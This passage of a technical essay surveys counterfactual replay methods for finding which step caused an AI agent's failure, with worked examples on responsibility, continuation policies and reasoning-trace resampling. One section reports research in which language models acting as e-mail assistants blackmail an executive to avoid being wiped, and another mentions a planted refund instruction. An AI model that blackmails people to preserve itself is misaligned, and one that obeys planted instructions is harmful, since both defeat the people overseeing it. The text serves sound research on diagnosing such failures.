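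The analyser is supposed to fix only the local error without giving away the solution, but it knows the answer, so its correction may still help more than the fix alone would. The published procedure also replays each correction only once and has no placebo, so lucky successes would shift the labels towards the start of the run. In successful runs, Zhang, Wang and colleagues corrupt a step and label it as the cause if the new run fails. The later steps run afresh there too, so some of those failures may be bad luck. They then used their labels for more than 2,000 runs to train a small model to identify the responsible step from the log.

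The experiments in *CausalFlow* used three proposed corrections per step. Only one of the four benchmarks, a set of Python programming problems, has an executor that can rerun the changed trace. On the other three, the method predicts the outcome, so 354 of its 555 successful repairs (64 per cent) are based on predictions.

Even on the Python problems, a success is weak evidence that the method found the cause. Self-Refine, in which a model revises its own answer without having to locate a responsible step, repaired 80 per cent of its failures there, against 41 per cent for *CausalFlow*, although its edits were larger.

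*DoVer* (2025) covers systems of several agents. It uses the log to form a hypothesis about what caused a failure, then tests it with a targeted change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe this change as an edit to a message or plan at a saved checkpoint, from which the system resumes. This needs software that can save and restore checkpoints, and adding that to existing systems took considerable engineering work. Some assessments, such as how much progress the changed run made, also rely on a language model as judge.

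REFLECT, a method that Lin and colleagues published in 2026, inserts a repair message into the recorded conversation and runs the agent again. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the repaired runs used temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness, while the placebo runs and the runs with repairs deliberately placed at wrong steps used 0.2. Temperature could explain part of any difference between the repaired runs and the others. A repair message can also include instructions for later steps, unlike the single replacement action in Canale and Soulis's benchmark.

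| Method | Who picks the replacement | Who continues | What the method compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay (Shah) | the agent's own policy, by a fresh draw | the same agent | share of bad outcomes against the recorded failure |
| ReplayRCA (Canale and Soulis) | a diagnosing model | the same agent | success rate against a placebo at the same step |
| AgenTracer (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | an analyser that knows the solution | the system, in a new simulation | new outcome against the recorded failure, first success wins |
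| *CausalFlow* | a language model, with three proposals | an executor on one benchmark, a prediction on three | best of three outcomes against the recorded failure |
| *DoVer* | a hypothesis from the log | the system, from a checkpoint | success or progress after the change |
| REFLECT (as Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe it) | a repair message at a suspected step | the same agent, at temperature 0 | repaired run against a placebo and wrong-step repairs at temperature 0.2 |

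Only ReplayRCA pairs each repair with a placebo at the same step and under the same settings. For the others, a reader has to consider how often the agent would have succeeded without the repair.

### Does the restored copy behave like the original?

All these comparisons assume that the investigator can restore the run correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that their copies often diverged from the original run because the saved state did not include the random-number generator's position. When they saved and restored that position too, the copies followed the original in all 24 states, at both rates of tool failure. Rebuilding the state by re-executing the recorded actions from the start, with the same random seed, worked equally well.

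Such a divergence does not matter if we want to know how the agent would do on average, as long as the copy is just as likely to meet each tool failure as the original was. But to tell us what would have happened on that particular occasion, the copy has to meet the same tool failures wherever the change does not affect them, which is impossible if the generator position has been lost.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's copies agreed with one another only because they shared a random seed, so even an average over continuations run this way can mislead. An investigator who ran five of them would start each with the same sequence of random draws, and could mistake one chance result for five independent ones.

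Hosted models add more randomness because their answers can vary for identical input. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to a hosted model with the same text and seed, none of the four repetitions they could compare gave the same answer. On a server they controlled, all 34 did. The hosted sample is very small, though.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, checked 71 real failures from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They re-executed the recorded code without a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. With the documented settings, 42 runs reproduced all the printed text, the database changes and the final verdict. Resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised that number to 68.

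If we ignore the printed text, the numbers are 66 and 70, so the gap shrinks from 26 runs to 4. Most of the mismatches were different expiry times for login tokens, which didn't affect the databases when the recorded code ran to the end. But a live agent reads the printed text and could react to it.

Two reconstructions of a run can have matching text and databases and still behave differently. Liu and Lu built two such reconstructions of one run, then added a short program that logged out and tried to use an earlier login token. The token still worked in one reconstruction, but the app rejected it in the other. An agent that continued from these two copies could have got quite different results.

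Requiring exact reproduction can also skew which failures people study. With the documented settings, only 4 of the 24 runs with at least 20 interactions passed Liu and Lu's full check, compared with 21 after the generator resets. Discarding runs that fail the check would remove most of the long runs, which are the hardest to diagnose by reading. Liu and Lu did not measure whether this would change which debugging method looks best. Checking only that the replay still fails would be too lenient, because 70 of the 71 runs passed that test under both settings and it would have caught none of these differences.

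## What if the agent makes the corrected mistake again later?

Even if the run is copied perfectly, an agent that continues under its own policy may make the corrected mistake again a few steps later. The run then fails as before and the replay shows no effect from the correction, so a mistake the agent tends to repeat can look harmless.

### The assassin who would have tried again

Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate this with an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water before dinner. The assassin's policy is to poison the water unless it already contains poison. In the recorded run, the assassin poisons it at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies.

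| | First chance | Second chance | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| recorded run | poison | leave alone | dies |
| first act changed, own policy continues | leave alone | poison | dies |
| first act changed, second act held as recorded | leave alone | leave alone | survives |

The first poisoning killed the victim. But if we change only that act, the assassin finds the water clean at the second chance and poisons it then, so the victim still dies. If we score survival as 1 and death as 0, the total counterfactual effect of the change is 0 − 0 = 0.

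Under the but-for test, the cause is the smallest set of actions that would have had to be different to avoid the outcome. Here we have to set both acts to "leave alone" to prevent the death, so the pair counts as its cause. But the assassin actually left the water alone at the second chance, and poisons it then only in the changed run.

Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose a condition they call counterfactual eligibility. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent has the same information at that step in the changed run as in the recorded one. At the second chance, the assassin knows the water is poisoned in one run and clean in the other, so the second act is not eligible. It can only be a contingency, a background condition that we hold fixed while testing the first act.

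Philosophers' standard alternative to the but-for test, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, lets us hold other actions at their recorded values while we change the suspected one. With the second act held at "leave alone", changing the first saves the victim, so the first poisoning alone is the cause. This is recorded continuation, and the effect is 1 − 0 = 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition gives the same result here, although it differs from Halpern and Pearl's in a companion story about a bodyguard.

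To find out how often the condition matters, they simulated a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes, with 50 runs for each of five game lengths. In the six-round game, the two players under study take 12 actions between them. In half of those runs, the but-for test identified at least three actions that fail the condition, and the Halpern-Pearl definition identified at least two. In the most extreme runs, correcting for this and a related flaw changed the players' total responsibility by 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the measure. The identified actions count as errors only if we accept the proposed conditions.

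### Less blame for a worse policy

Responsibility can also come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, compare a candidate who wins an election 11–0 with one who wins 6–5, and hold each supporter less responsible for the first victory. In the version that Triantafyllou and colleagues use, an agent's degree of responsibility is the largest value of

$$\frac{m}{k}, \qquad k = \text{actions in the cause} + \text{actions in the contingency},$$

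over all the causes in which the agent takes part, where $m$ is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause. Reversing the 6–5 result takes one changed vote, so each supporter gets 1. Reversing the 11–0 result takes six, so each gets 1/6.

Suppose two assassins both poison the water at the first chance. One would not have tried again, so changing the first act is enough to save the victim, and the degree of responsibility is 1/1 = 1. The other would have tried again, so we also have to hold the second act fixed. That makes $k = 2$, and the degree of responsibility falls to 1/2. If this assassin had ten chances and would have used any of them, the degree would fall to 1/10.

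The more determined assassin therefore gets less blame for the same murder. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that an agent should not be able to reduce its responsibility by adopting a policy that would make more mistakes in the changed run.

The loophole comes from counting the second act as part of the contingency instead of the cause. The plain but-for test counts both acts as part of the cause, so the determined assassin's blame is 2/2 = 1. That amount is sensible, even though the test's list of causes is odd.

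Their repair is to leave the agent's own held actions out of the count. If $w$ is the number of those actions, the fraction becomes

$$\frac{m}{k - w},$$

which is 1/(2 − 1) = 1 for the determined assassin, the same as for the other one. They also replace the maximum with a weighted average over all causes and contingencies, so that an agent with many ways of preventing the outcome can be more responsible than an agent with only one.

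Other people's held actions still count. If a second assassin had been waiting to poison the water, the first would again get 1/2. The repair stops an assassin from reducing their blame with their own backup plan, but they could still halve it by recruiting an accomplice.

### Resampling one sentence at a time

The same problem arises in experiments on written reasoning. Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. We can treat its sentences as actions, cut the text off just before one of them, and let the model write the rest again.

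In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for every sentence in 20 reasoning traces by DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten competition mathematics problems that the model solves 25 to 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. They generated 100 continuations at every sentence, or about 14,400 for an average trace of 144 sentences.

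A fresh draw often says the same thing in other words, which tells us little about whether the original sentence mattered. Bogdan and colleagues therefore convert sentences into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and keep only continuations whose first sentence is sufficiently different from the original. Their score for sentence $S_i$ is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big].$$

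Here $T_i$ is the replacement sentence, $A'$ is the final answer after it, and $A$ is the final answer when the original sentence stays and only the later text changes. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are identical. The second arm is a placebo replay because it keeps the original sentence. The score has no sign, so we cannot tell from it whether a sentence helped or hurt.

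One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three bits. The share of correct continuations falls between sentences 6 and 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal first. If the investigator forces an immediate answer at that point instead of letting the model continue, as some earlier studies did, the jump disappears because the model has not yet done the calculation.

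Across the traces, sentences that set out a plan or express doubt had higher scores than those that recall facts or calculate. The pattern was similar in a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

A low score is harder to interpret, because the sentence may be irrelevant or the model may make the same point two sentences later. The filter misses such repetition because it checks only the replacement sentence. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally examine how models correct their reasoning after a change. They also warn that the score becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten of the 100 replacements differ in meaning from the original.

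### Ideas that come back

The follow-up, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), deals directly with the returning idea. It studies a test scenario in which a model acts as an e-mail assistant at a fictional company. The e-mails reveal that the company will wipe the assistant at five o'clock and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The paper examines whether sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" cause the model to blackmail him.

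Macar and colleagues took 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four models (a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1 Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1) and again drew 100 continuations per sentence. All sentence types looked about equally important under the *Thought Anchors* score. Removed ideas often reappeared later, which could hide real differences between the types.

They therefore measured how hard it is to keep an idea out, which they call resilience:

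1. Cut the text before the target sentence and let the model continue.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the target.
3. If it is close enough, count one round, cut the text there and let the model continue again.
4. Stop when the idea no longer returns, or after a fixed maximum number of rounds.

A statement's resilience is the number of rounds it takes to remove it. Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience of any type in all four models, at about one to four rounds. Planning statements were harder to remove.

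A stricter score, which Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance, requires the idea to stay away for the rest of the reasoning:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big].$$

Planning sentences stood out on this score, while self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. If two outcomes are about equally likely, a divergence of that size shifts their probabilities by roughly two to four percentage points. Inserting self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail.

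Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and do not claim to have shown that the models lack a drive for self-preservation. Their replays remove a sentence, but the e-mails about the wipe remain in the prompt. A motive that the model never writes down would still be there after every round.

A second experiment suggests that models also tend to undo corrections they would not have written themselves. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar second thoughts into the reasoning. Some sentences were handwritten or taken from other contexts, and others the same model had produced when resampled at that point. The handwritten and borrowed sentences hardly changed the final rate of blackmail. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets eliminated blackmail entirely.

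The immediate reactions differ less. The model ignored 25 per cent of handwritten sentences and 11 per cent of resampled ones. In mathematics problems, it instead ignored more of the resampled sentences (32 per cent) than the handwritten ones (9 per cent). An investigator who forces an unusual action on an agent may therefore measure its resistance to the edit as well as the importance of the step, but how much this matters depends on the task.

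Some influences are spread across many sentences. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 questions on which the hint worked. For each, they took a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it, copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times for each length of opening. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Replacing any one of these sentences would therefore change little.

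### Change the action once, or change the habit?

Counterfactual++ importance goes beyond changing one action. We can separate the two questions by defining a second policy $\pi'$, which behaves like the agent's policy $\pi$ except that it never makes the mistake in question:

$$\text{one-off change: } Q^{\pi}(s_t, a'_t) \qquad\qquad \text{persistent change: } V^{\pi'}(s_t).$$

A one-off change corrects the mistake only at this step, so it measures the effect of that one mistake, given how the agent behaves afterwards. A persistent change also corrects any later repeats, so it measures the effect of the habit from this step on. In the assassin example, the one-off value is 0 and the persistent value is 1.

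A developer who plans to retrain an agent or rewrite its instructions needs the persistent value, because the new version will behave differently at every step. But this value is a poor way to locate the step where the agent went wrong. If an agent makes the same mistake at steps 4, 9 and 15, correcting it from step 1 onward gives the same result as correcting it from step 4 onward. Someone also has to decide what counts as the same mistake, because an agent prevented from taking one harmful action may take a (slightly) different one with the same effect.

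The simplest way to construct $\pi'$ is to redraw the agent's action whenever it is about to repeat the mistake. This fails for an agent that always takes the same action in the same situation, like the assassin, so someone has to specify what that agent does instead. Swapping in another model would also change the rest of the agent's behavior.

The answer changes if we instead correct the step once, run many continuations and keep only those in which the agent doesn't repeat the mistake, though this may seem easier. Suppose half of an agent's refund cases are simple and half are complicated, and the difference becomes clear only after the corrected step. The agent repeats its mistake in 10 per cent of simple cases and 90 per cent of complicated ones, and a repeat always makes the run fail. Without a repeat, 90 per cent of simple cases and 30 per cent of complicated ones succeed.

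| What the investigator does | Success rate |
|---|---|
| corrects the step once | 42% |
| prevents the mistake at every later step | 60% |
| corrects the step once and keeps only runs without a repeat | 84% |

The last figure is too high because nine out of ten of the remaining runs are simple cases. Keeping only the runs where the agent doesn't repeat the mistake also selects for situations where it was unlikely to repeat it.

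As written, the formula for counterfactual++ importance applies this kind of selection to only one of the two arms. But the resilience procedure that supplies the runs is closer to preventing each repeat, since it keeps the text up to the point where the idea returns and resamples only what follows. The final requirement that nothing similar appears anywhere can still select among runs. For example, a long continuation has more chances to fail that test than a short one.

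This matters most for the planning sentences. A model that commits blackmail will nearly always write down a plan for it, so continuations that never contain such a plan will mostly end without blackmail. Part of the high score for planning therefore follows from the definition. The low score for self-preservation is easier to trust, because this kind of selection is more likely to create a difference than to hide one.

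Selection also discards most of the data when a fault is persistent. If an agent has a 20 per cent chance of repeating its mistake at each of 20 later steps, only about one continuation in 87 will contain no repeat.

### How often do corrected mistakes return?

Some methods assume that an agent rarely repeats a corrected mistake. In *InT* (2026), a model checks its own reasoning against a reference solution and replaces only the first wrong step, because later errors often result from earlier ones. This is reasonable when a wrong number is carried from line to line, but less so when two errors come from the same misunderstanding, since correcting the first error leaves the misunderstanding in place.

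*Wink* (2026) gives only limited support to the optimistic view for coding agents. Its system detects misbehaviour, such as calling the same tool repeatedly with the same input, and sends the agent guidance on how to correct course. In runs with a single intervention, a language model judged the next 15 steps and found that the agent had recovered in 90.93 per cent of cases. This selection favours recovery because it excludes runs in which the misbehaviour returned and triggered another intervention. Like REFLECT's repair messages, the guidance can also steer later steps.

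Changing a single step or word in written reasoning often has no measurable effect, so *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) removes groups of steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly no matter which step resampling starts from.

Good habits can hide a step's importance, just as bad ones can. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) starts from successful reasoning, replaces one step with a corrupted version and lets the model rewrite the rest. If the model usually recovers, the step gets a low score and becomes a candidate for removal. On ten questions, pruning such steps raised the average score of the remaining steps from 0.41 to 0.88. A low score shows that the model could do without the step on that occasion, but the model may have recovered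 by taking the same step later, so it may still need the ability to take such steps.

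## What if the later actions are kept as they were recorded?

If the agent can react during a replay, the result combines what the changed action did to the world with what the agent then did differently. Recorded continuation removes the agent's reaction, so the investigator sees how the world alone responds. For software agents, it also takes the least compute, because it needs only the environment and the list of recorded actions. Nobody has to run the model again, so the agent's randomness cannot affect the result.

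Under recorded continuation, reading the document in the refund example gets credit for 3 points, which the agent's template habit then cancels. To split the effect exactly, we need one more score, for the case where the agent skips the document but still uses the template. Suppose this score is also 0.

| | Then guess, as in the recorded run | Then use the template, as after reading |
|---|---|---|
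| skip the document (recorded) | 0 | 0 |
| read the document | 3 | 0 |

The recorded run is at the top left, and the replay with the agent's own policy is at the bottom right. The other two cells are hybrids that combine the first action of one run with the second action of the other. Recorded continuation gives the hybrid at the bottom left.

### Splitting the total effect

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* defines the effects as differences between such cells. Write $Y(a, b)$ for the outcome of a run with action $a$ at step $t$ and with all its later actions copied from the run that has $b$ at step $t$. If $a_t$ is the recorded action, $a'_t$ the replacement and $y$ the recorded outcome, then

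$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total counterfactual effect} &= \mathbb{E}[\,Y(a'_t, a'_t) \mid \tau\,] - y,\\
\text{effect through later actions} &= \mathbb{E}[\,Y(a_t, a'_t) \mid \tau\,] - y,\\
\text{effect through states} &= \mathbb{E}[\,Y(a'_t, a_t) \mid \tau\,] - y.
\end{aligned}$$

Conditioning on the trajectory $\tau$ restricts the averages to chance events compatible with the record. This gives the total effect under the same luck, whereas $Q^{\pi}(s_t, a'_t) - y$ uses fresh draws. The paper calls the second quantity the total agent-specific effect and the third, which results from keeping the later actions as recorded, the state-specific effect.

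In the refund table, the two parts are 0 and 3, but the total is 0, so the parts don't add up to the total. Reading the document gains 3 points only if the agent then guesses, and using the template loses those 3 points only if the agent has read the document. Neither part includes that loss, because each hybrid changes only one thing from the recorded run.

The paper's solution is to measure the state part in the other column of the table. We start from the changed run, keep its later actions and put the recorded action back at step $t$:

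$$\text{reverse state effect} = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(a_t, a'_t) \mid \tau\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y(a'_t, a'_t) \mid \tau\,].$$

The total is then the effect through later actions minus the reverse state effect. Both terms contain $\mathbb{E}[Y(a_t, a'_t) \mid \tau]$, which cancels when we subtract. In the table, we move right along the top row and then down the right-hand column. We subtract the reverse effect because it goes up that column.

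We could also move down the left-hand column first and then right along the bottom row. That route attributes 3 points to the document and −3 to the agent's reaction, whereas the paper's route attributes 0 to each. Both routes correctly total 0. How much of an effect we attribute to later decisions therefore depends partly on the route, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one.

### A patient who might have survived

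The paper's main example is a simulated sepsis patient treated by a clinician and an AI assistant. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight treatments, and the clinician accepts or overrides the recommendation. The treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

In the recorded run, the AI recommended mechanical ventilation at step 10, the clinician agreed, and the treatment failed. If the clinician had given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead, the treatment would have had an 82 per cent chance of success. The recorded failure counts as 0, so the total effect is 0.82.

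Now suppose that the patient still gets ventilation at step 10, but that the clinician and the AI afterwards do what they would have done after vasopressors. The chance of success is then about 0.374, which is the effect through later actions. The reverse state effect is 0.374 − 0.82 = −0.446, so

$$0.82 = 0.374 - (-0.446).$$

About 45.6 per cent of the total effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have responded, and 54.4 per cent from the patient's condition.

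The hybrid run is strange because both treat the patient as if his condition were different from what it is. Even so, it succeeds more than a third of the time with the original decision at step 10 unchanged, so the later treatments were also part of the problem. Recorded continuation would combine vasopressors at step 10 with the treatments the patient actually received afterwards, so the 0.446 is not its result either. The refund table shows that the two versions of the state effect can differ.

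The paper suggests using the split to adjust blame. We may expect a clinician to foresee what a drug does to the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will react. Leaving out the AI's reactions gives the clinician 73.5 per cent of the blame for the decision at step 10. The other 26.5 per cent is the AI's share of the effect, which is larger than the 19.1 per cent that comes through the clinician's own later choices.

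All these figures depend on an assumption about chance called noise monotonicity, which fixes one order for the possible outcomes of each event, whatever the action. Oberst and Sontag's four-outcome example shows how much the choice of order can matter. In the sepsis experiments, five other randomly chosen orders gave similar average results. This suggests that the averages don't depend much on the order, but it is weaker evidence about the split for one patient.

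### When both parts are negative and the total is positive

The simple sum fails badly in a second experiment, where two actors in a grid world follow instructions from a language model planner to collect and deliver coloured objects. An actor loses points for crossing a coloured cell, but far fewer if it is carrying an object of the same colour.

In the recorded run, the second actor carries a pink object across four pink cells and loses 25 points on each. The replacement action makes it pick up a green object instead, and the planner then sends the actor along the green route. In the published example, total reward rises from 183.2 to 199.0.

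Both hybrids score much lower than the recorded run. In one, the actor carries the green object along the pink route, and in the other it carries the pink object along the green route. Either way, it crosses four cells of the wrong colour and loses at least 30 points on each. Both parts of the effect are therefore negative, and so is their sum, although the total effect is positive. The paper's measurements, which use discounted rewards, confirm that the simple sum does not equal the total effect in this scenario and that the formula with the reverse effect does.

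In the same environment, recorded continuation can miss an effect. If we change the planner's instruction instead of the actor's choice, the total effect is the same, but the state effect is zero. The instruction affects the environment only through what the actors do, so if they repeat their recorded actions, nothing changes.

This matters for language-model agents, whose logs are full of plans, messages and decisions that have no effect until someone acts on them. Suppose we take Shah's example of the planted refund instruction and change the agent's decision from refunding to refusing, but keep the recorded call that issues the refund. The money still goes out, so recorded continuation would assign no blame to the decision and all of it to the refund call, which a casual reader of the log would suspect anyway.

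### Freezing one agent and letting another react

With several agents, an investigator might want to hold some agents' actions fixed and let the others respond. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the effect of an AI's recommendation comes from the clinician's reactions. An alternative treatment may look better only because it would have prompted the clinician to step in.

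The obvious test can miss changes in the clinician's behavior. It shows the clinician the alternative recommendation, keeps the AI's later actions as recorded, and blocks any direct effect of the alternative treatment on the patient. For example, if a clinician ignores the recommendations and takes over whenever the patient is in a critical state, the patient's state stays as recorded, so the clinician never behaves differently and the effect is always zero. In reality, a different treatment could have changed the patient's condition, and therefore whether the clinician took over.

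Their method uses three runs:

1. Make the change, let everyone react, and note what the clinician does.
2. Take the AI's actions from the recorded run.
3. Keep the recorded recommendation at the examined step, and afterwards combine the clinician's actions from the first run with the AI's from the second.

The clinician's actions come from a run in which the AI could respond, and we fix the AI's actions as recorded only when we compute the outcome. The clinician-specific effect is the difference between the third outcome and the recorded one.

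In simulated sepsis runs, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues varied how much the clinician trusts the AI. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, close to 40 per cent of the AI's alternative actions with a large total effect (at least 0.8) had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician alone. A replay that kept the clinician's actions as recorded would misjudge many of these alternatives.

As with the earlier parts, the separate effects of the two agents, the clinician and the AI, do not add up to their joint effect. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* found discrepancies of up to 95 per cent across 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed sepsis runs. The paper uses the Shapley value to divide the joint effect between the two agents, so their shares always add up to it.

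### Blaming the bodyguard

Freezing the later actions can also make someone seem to blame who could not have changed the outcome. In an example by Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard has one dose of antidote and puts it into the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. The antidote works only in the same drink as the poison, so the victim dies. If the assassin's action is frozen, the bodyguard seems to blame, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But the assassin would have seen that too and poisoned the water.

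| | Antidote | Poison | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| recorded run | water | wine | dies |
| guard's act changed, assassin reacts | wine | water | dies |
| guard's act changed, assassin's act held as recorded | wine | wine | survives |

The guard's choice has no effect under own-policy continuation. Under recorded continuation, it determines whether the target lives or dies, but only because we have forced the assassin to poison the one drink that is now safe. Keeping the later act fixed gave the sensible answer for the assassin who would have tried again, but here it gives the wrong one.

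The verdict depends on the assassin's policy. Suppose the assassin hadn't seen the guard and had chosen the wine by tossing a coin. With the same toss, the poison would have gone into the wine anyway, so the guard really could have saved the victim by putting the antidote there. The log could be identical in both cases, so an investigator who doesn't know why a later action happened can't tell from the log whether it is safe to freeze that action.

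### Contingencies and the Halpern-Pearl definition

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition allows a choice of what to freeze. In the version for sequences of decisions that Triantafyllou and colleagues use, a set of actions $A$ is a cause of the outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The actions and the outcome really happened.
2. Some change to $A$ would have prevented the outcome, with some set $W$ of other actions held at their recorded values.
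3. No smaller part of $A$ meets the first two conditions.

The set $W$ is the contingency. If $W$ is empty, the test uses own-policy continuation, and if it contains every later action, the test uses recorded continuation. $W$ can also contain only some of the later actions, and $A$ counts as a cause if at least one suitable $W$ exists. The guard's choice passes the test because we can put the poisoning into $W$. The poisoning also passes, since poison in the water would have met the antidote.

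Halpern insists on recorded values because "only what happens in the actual situation should matter". Triantafyllou and colleagues reply that the assassin's action belongs to the actual situation only together with the information it was based on. The assassin chose the wine because the antidote was in the water, which is no longer true in the changed run.

One known remedy is to rank possible worlds by how normal they are and ignore tests that rely on abnormal ones. Given the assassin's intentions, a world with poison and antidote in the same drink is abnormal. But excluding that world means the poisoning no longer counts as a cause either, which leaves the death with no cause.

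Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute the mistake to the third condition, which removes superfluous actions from $A$ but doesn't check $W$. In the guard's case, $W$ contains the poisoning, which is a complete cause by itself. They therefore require that $A$ and $W$ together contain no smaller combination that also qualifies. They call this requirement actual cause-witness minimality and add it to counterfactual eligibility, their condition from the assassin example.

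Their own definition meets both requirements. It starts from a but-for cause and divides its actions according to what the agents knew:

- Actions for which the agent has the same information in both runs form the cause.
- Actions for which the information differs form the contingency.

For the victim with the bodyguard, the poisoning is the only but-for cause because the assassin's information is the same in both runs. Unlike Halpern and Pearl's definition, this one allows contingencies in which someone takes an action that nobody actually took, so it is not a form of recorded continuation.

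### How often the definitions disagree in a card game

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions in a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each player starts with cards numbered 1 to $N$. In every round, a prize card turns up, each player reveals one card at the same time, and the team with the higher combined bid wins the value of the prize. Players discard the cards they have used.

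In most six-round games, the Halpern-Pearl definition finds at least 13 causes of the team's failure to win, and at least four of them break the minimality rule. The but-for test always satisfies that rule. Requiring the smallest possible contingencies reduces the violations but does not eliminate them.

Whether this changes anyone's responsibility depends on how we compute responsibility. When Triantafyllou and colleagues removed the causes that broke the minimality rule, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility changed in only one of 250 games. This is probably because that measure uses only the largest fraction among all causes. The results of methods that average over many causes could change a lot.

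These counts come from players who follow simple fixed rules. The investigators knew those rules and all the chance events, and they considered only combinations of at most four actions. A developer with one log from a language-model agent has much less information.

### When the recorded action is impossible

Goofspiel also shows the main practical problem with recorded continuation. In one five-round game, the prizes come up in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and all four players match every prize, so the game ends in a 0–0 draw. Under Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition, the first player's opening 5 is a cause of the draw. If that player had opened with the 1 and then followed the usual rules, the team would have won by a point.

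We can't test this with recorded continuation. The recorded action for the last round is to play the 1, which the player has already used. Any change causes the same problem, since a player can replace a card only with one recorded for a later round. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, we can avoid the problem by leaving that round out of the contingency, but an investigator who wants to keep every later action as recorded can't finish the game legally.

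The investigator then needs a rule for recorded actions that the change has made impossible. They might skip those actions, count the run as a failure or let the agent choose again. Each rule is a different continuation policy and can produce a different verdict. One compromise, used by Tsirtsis and colleagues, is to allow a limited number of further changes to the actions.

Actions that are possible but make no sense are harder to notice because they produce no error message. Suppose an agent looks up the wrong customer's order and then refunds it. We correct the lookup, but the recorded refund call still contains the wrong order number, so the replay refunds the wrong customer again and the correction seems useless. Longer runs may contain more of these actions.

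### Editing one step of written reasoning

In written reasoning, we can always keep the recorded continuation, because any sentence can follow any other. We can delete or alter one step, leave the remaining text as it was, and ask for the answer. But the later sentences often still contain what the step contributed before the edit.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports such a test on four models' solutions to competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. The test removes one step at a time, and a judge produces an answer from the rest. For every model and at all five levels of difficulty, more than 90 per cent of the steps could be removed individually without changing the judge's answer. The few critical steps were mostly in problems of intermediate difficulty, not in the hardest ones.

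*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* found such null results in the vast majority of its single-step tests and attributes them to redundancy. Suppose a solution states an intermediate result twice. Deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, so both look irrelevant, although the answer may depend on having at least one of them. This is the opposite of the double counting in the refund example.

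To remove steps in groups, the paper first cuts each solution to the shortest opening from which the model can already answer correctly. It then removes steps one at a time, as long as the model is still right in at least four of five attempts when made to answer immediately. The remaining text must also be text that the model would be reasonably likely to write.

Across five models and two sets of problems, an average of 18 to 31 per cent of the steps in that opening were enough. The method used signals from inside the model to choose which steps to remove. Removing steps in random order did almost as well, leaving 22 to 33 per cent. This suggests that many different selections of steps can support the same answer, so a step kept in one selection may be unnecessary in another.

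A step may have been decisive when the model wrote it even if deleting it later has no effect. In Bogdan and colleagues' problem about binary digits, for example, the model decides to convert the number to decimal. If we delete only the sentence stating this decision, the conversion and its result remain in the text that follows, and the model can read the answer from them. Resampling from that point tests whether the model would have done the conversion without first deciding to.

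## What if the rest of the run is played optimally, or by a stronger agent?

A correction can look worthless because the agent fails to take advantage of it, or because the recorded actions that follow no longer make sense. Optimal continuation avoids both problems by assuming that every later action is the best available. The replay then shows which outcomes were still possible after an action, whether or not the agent would have reached them.

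### Which step closed off the good outcomes?

Under optimal continuation, the state value $V^{*}(s_t)$ is the best expected outcome still within reach at step $t$. An action costs as much as it lowers that value:

$$\text{loss at step } t = V^{*}(s_t) - Q^{*}(s_t, a_t) \ge 0.$$

This loss is the per-step regret. It can't be negative, because no action does better than the best one, so the best action has zero loss and no action gets positive credit.

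If the rest of the run is played optimally, an early mistake counts only for the points that no later play could recover. In the refund run, the best achievable score was 10 at the start, 6 after the agent skipped the document and 0 after it guessed, so skipping lost 4 points and guessing lost 6. If the colleague had known the policy by heart, asking would have scored 10 with or without the document. Skipping would then have lost nothing, and guessing would have lost all 10 points.

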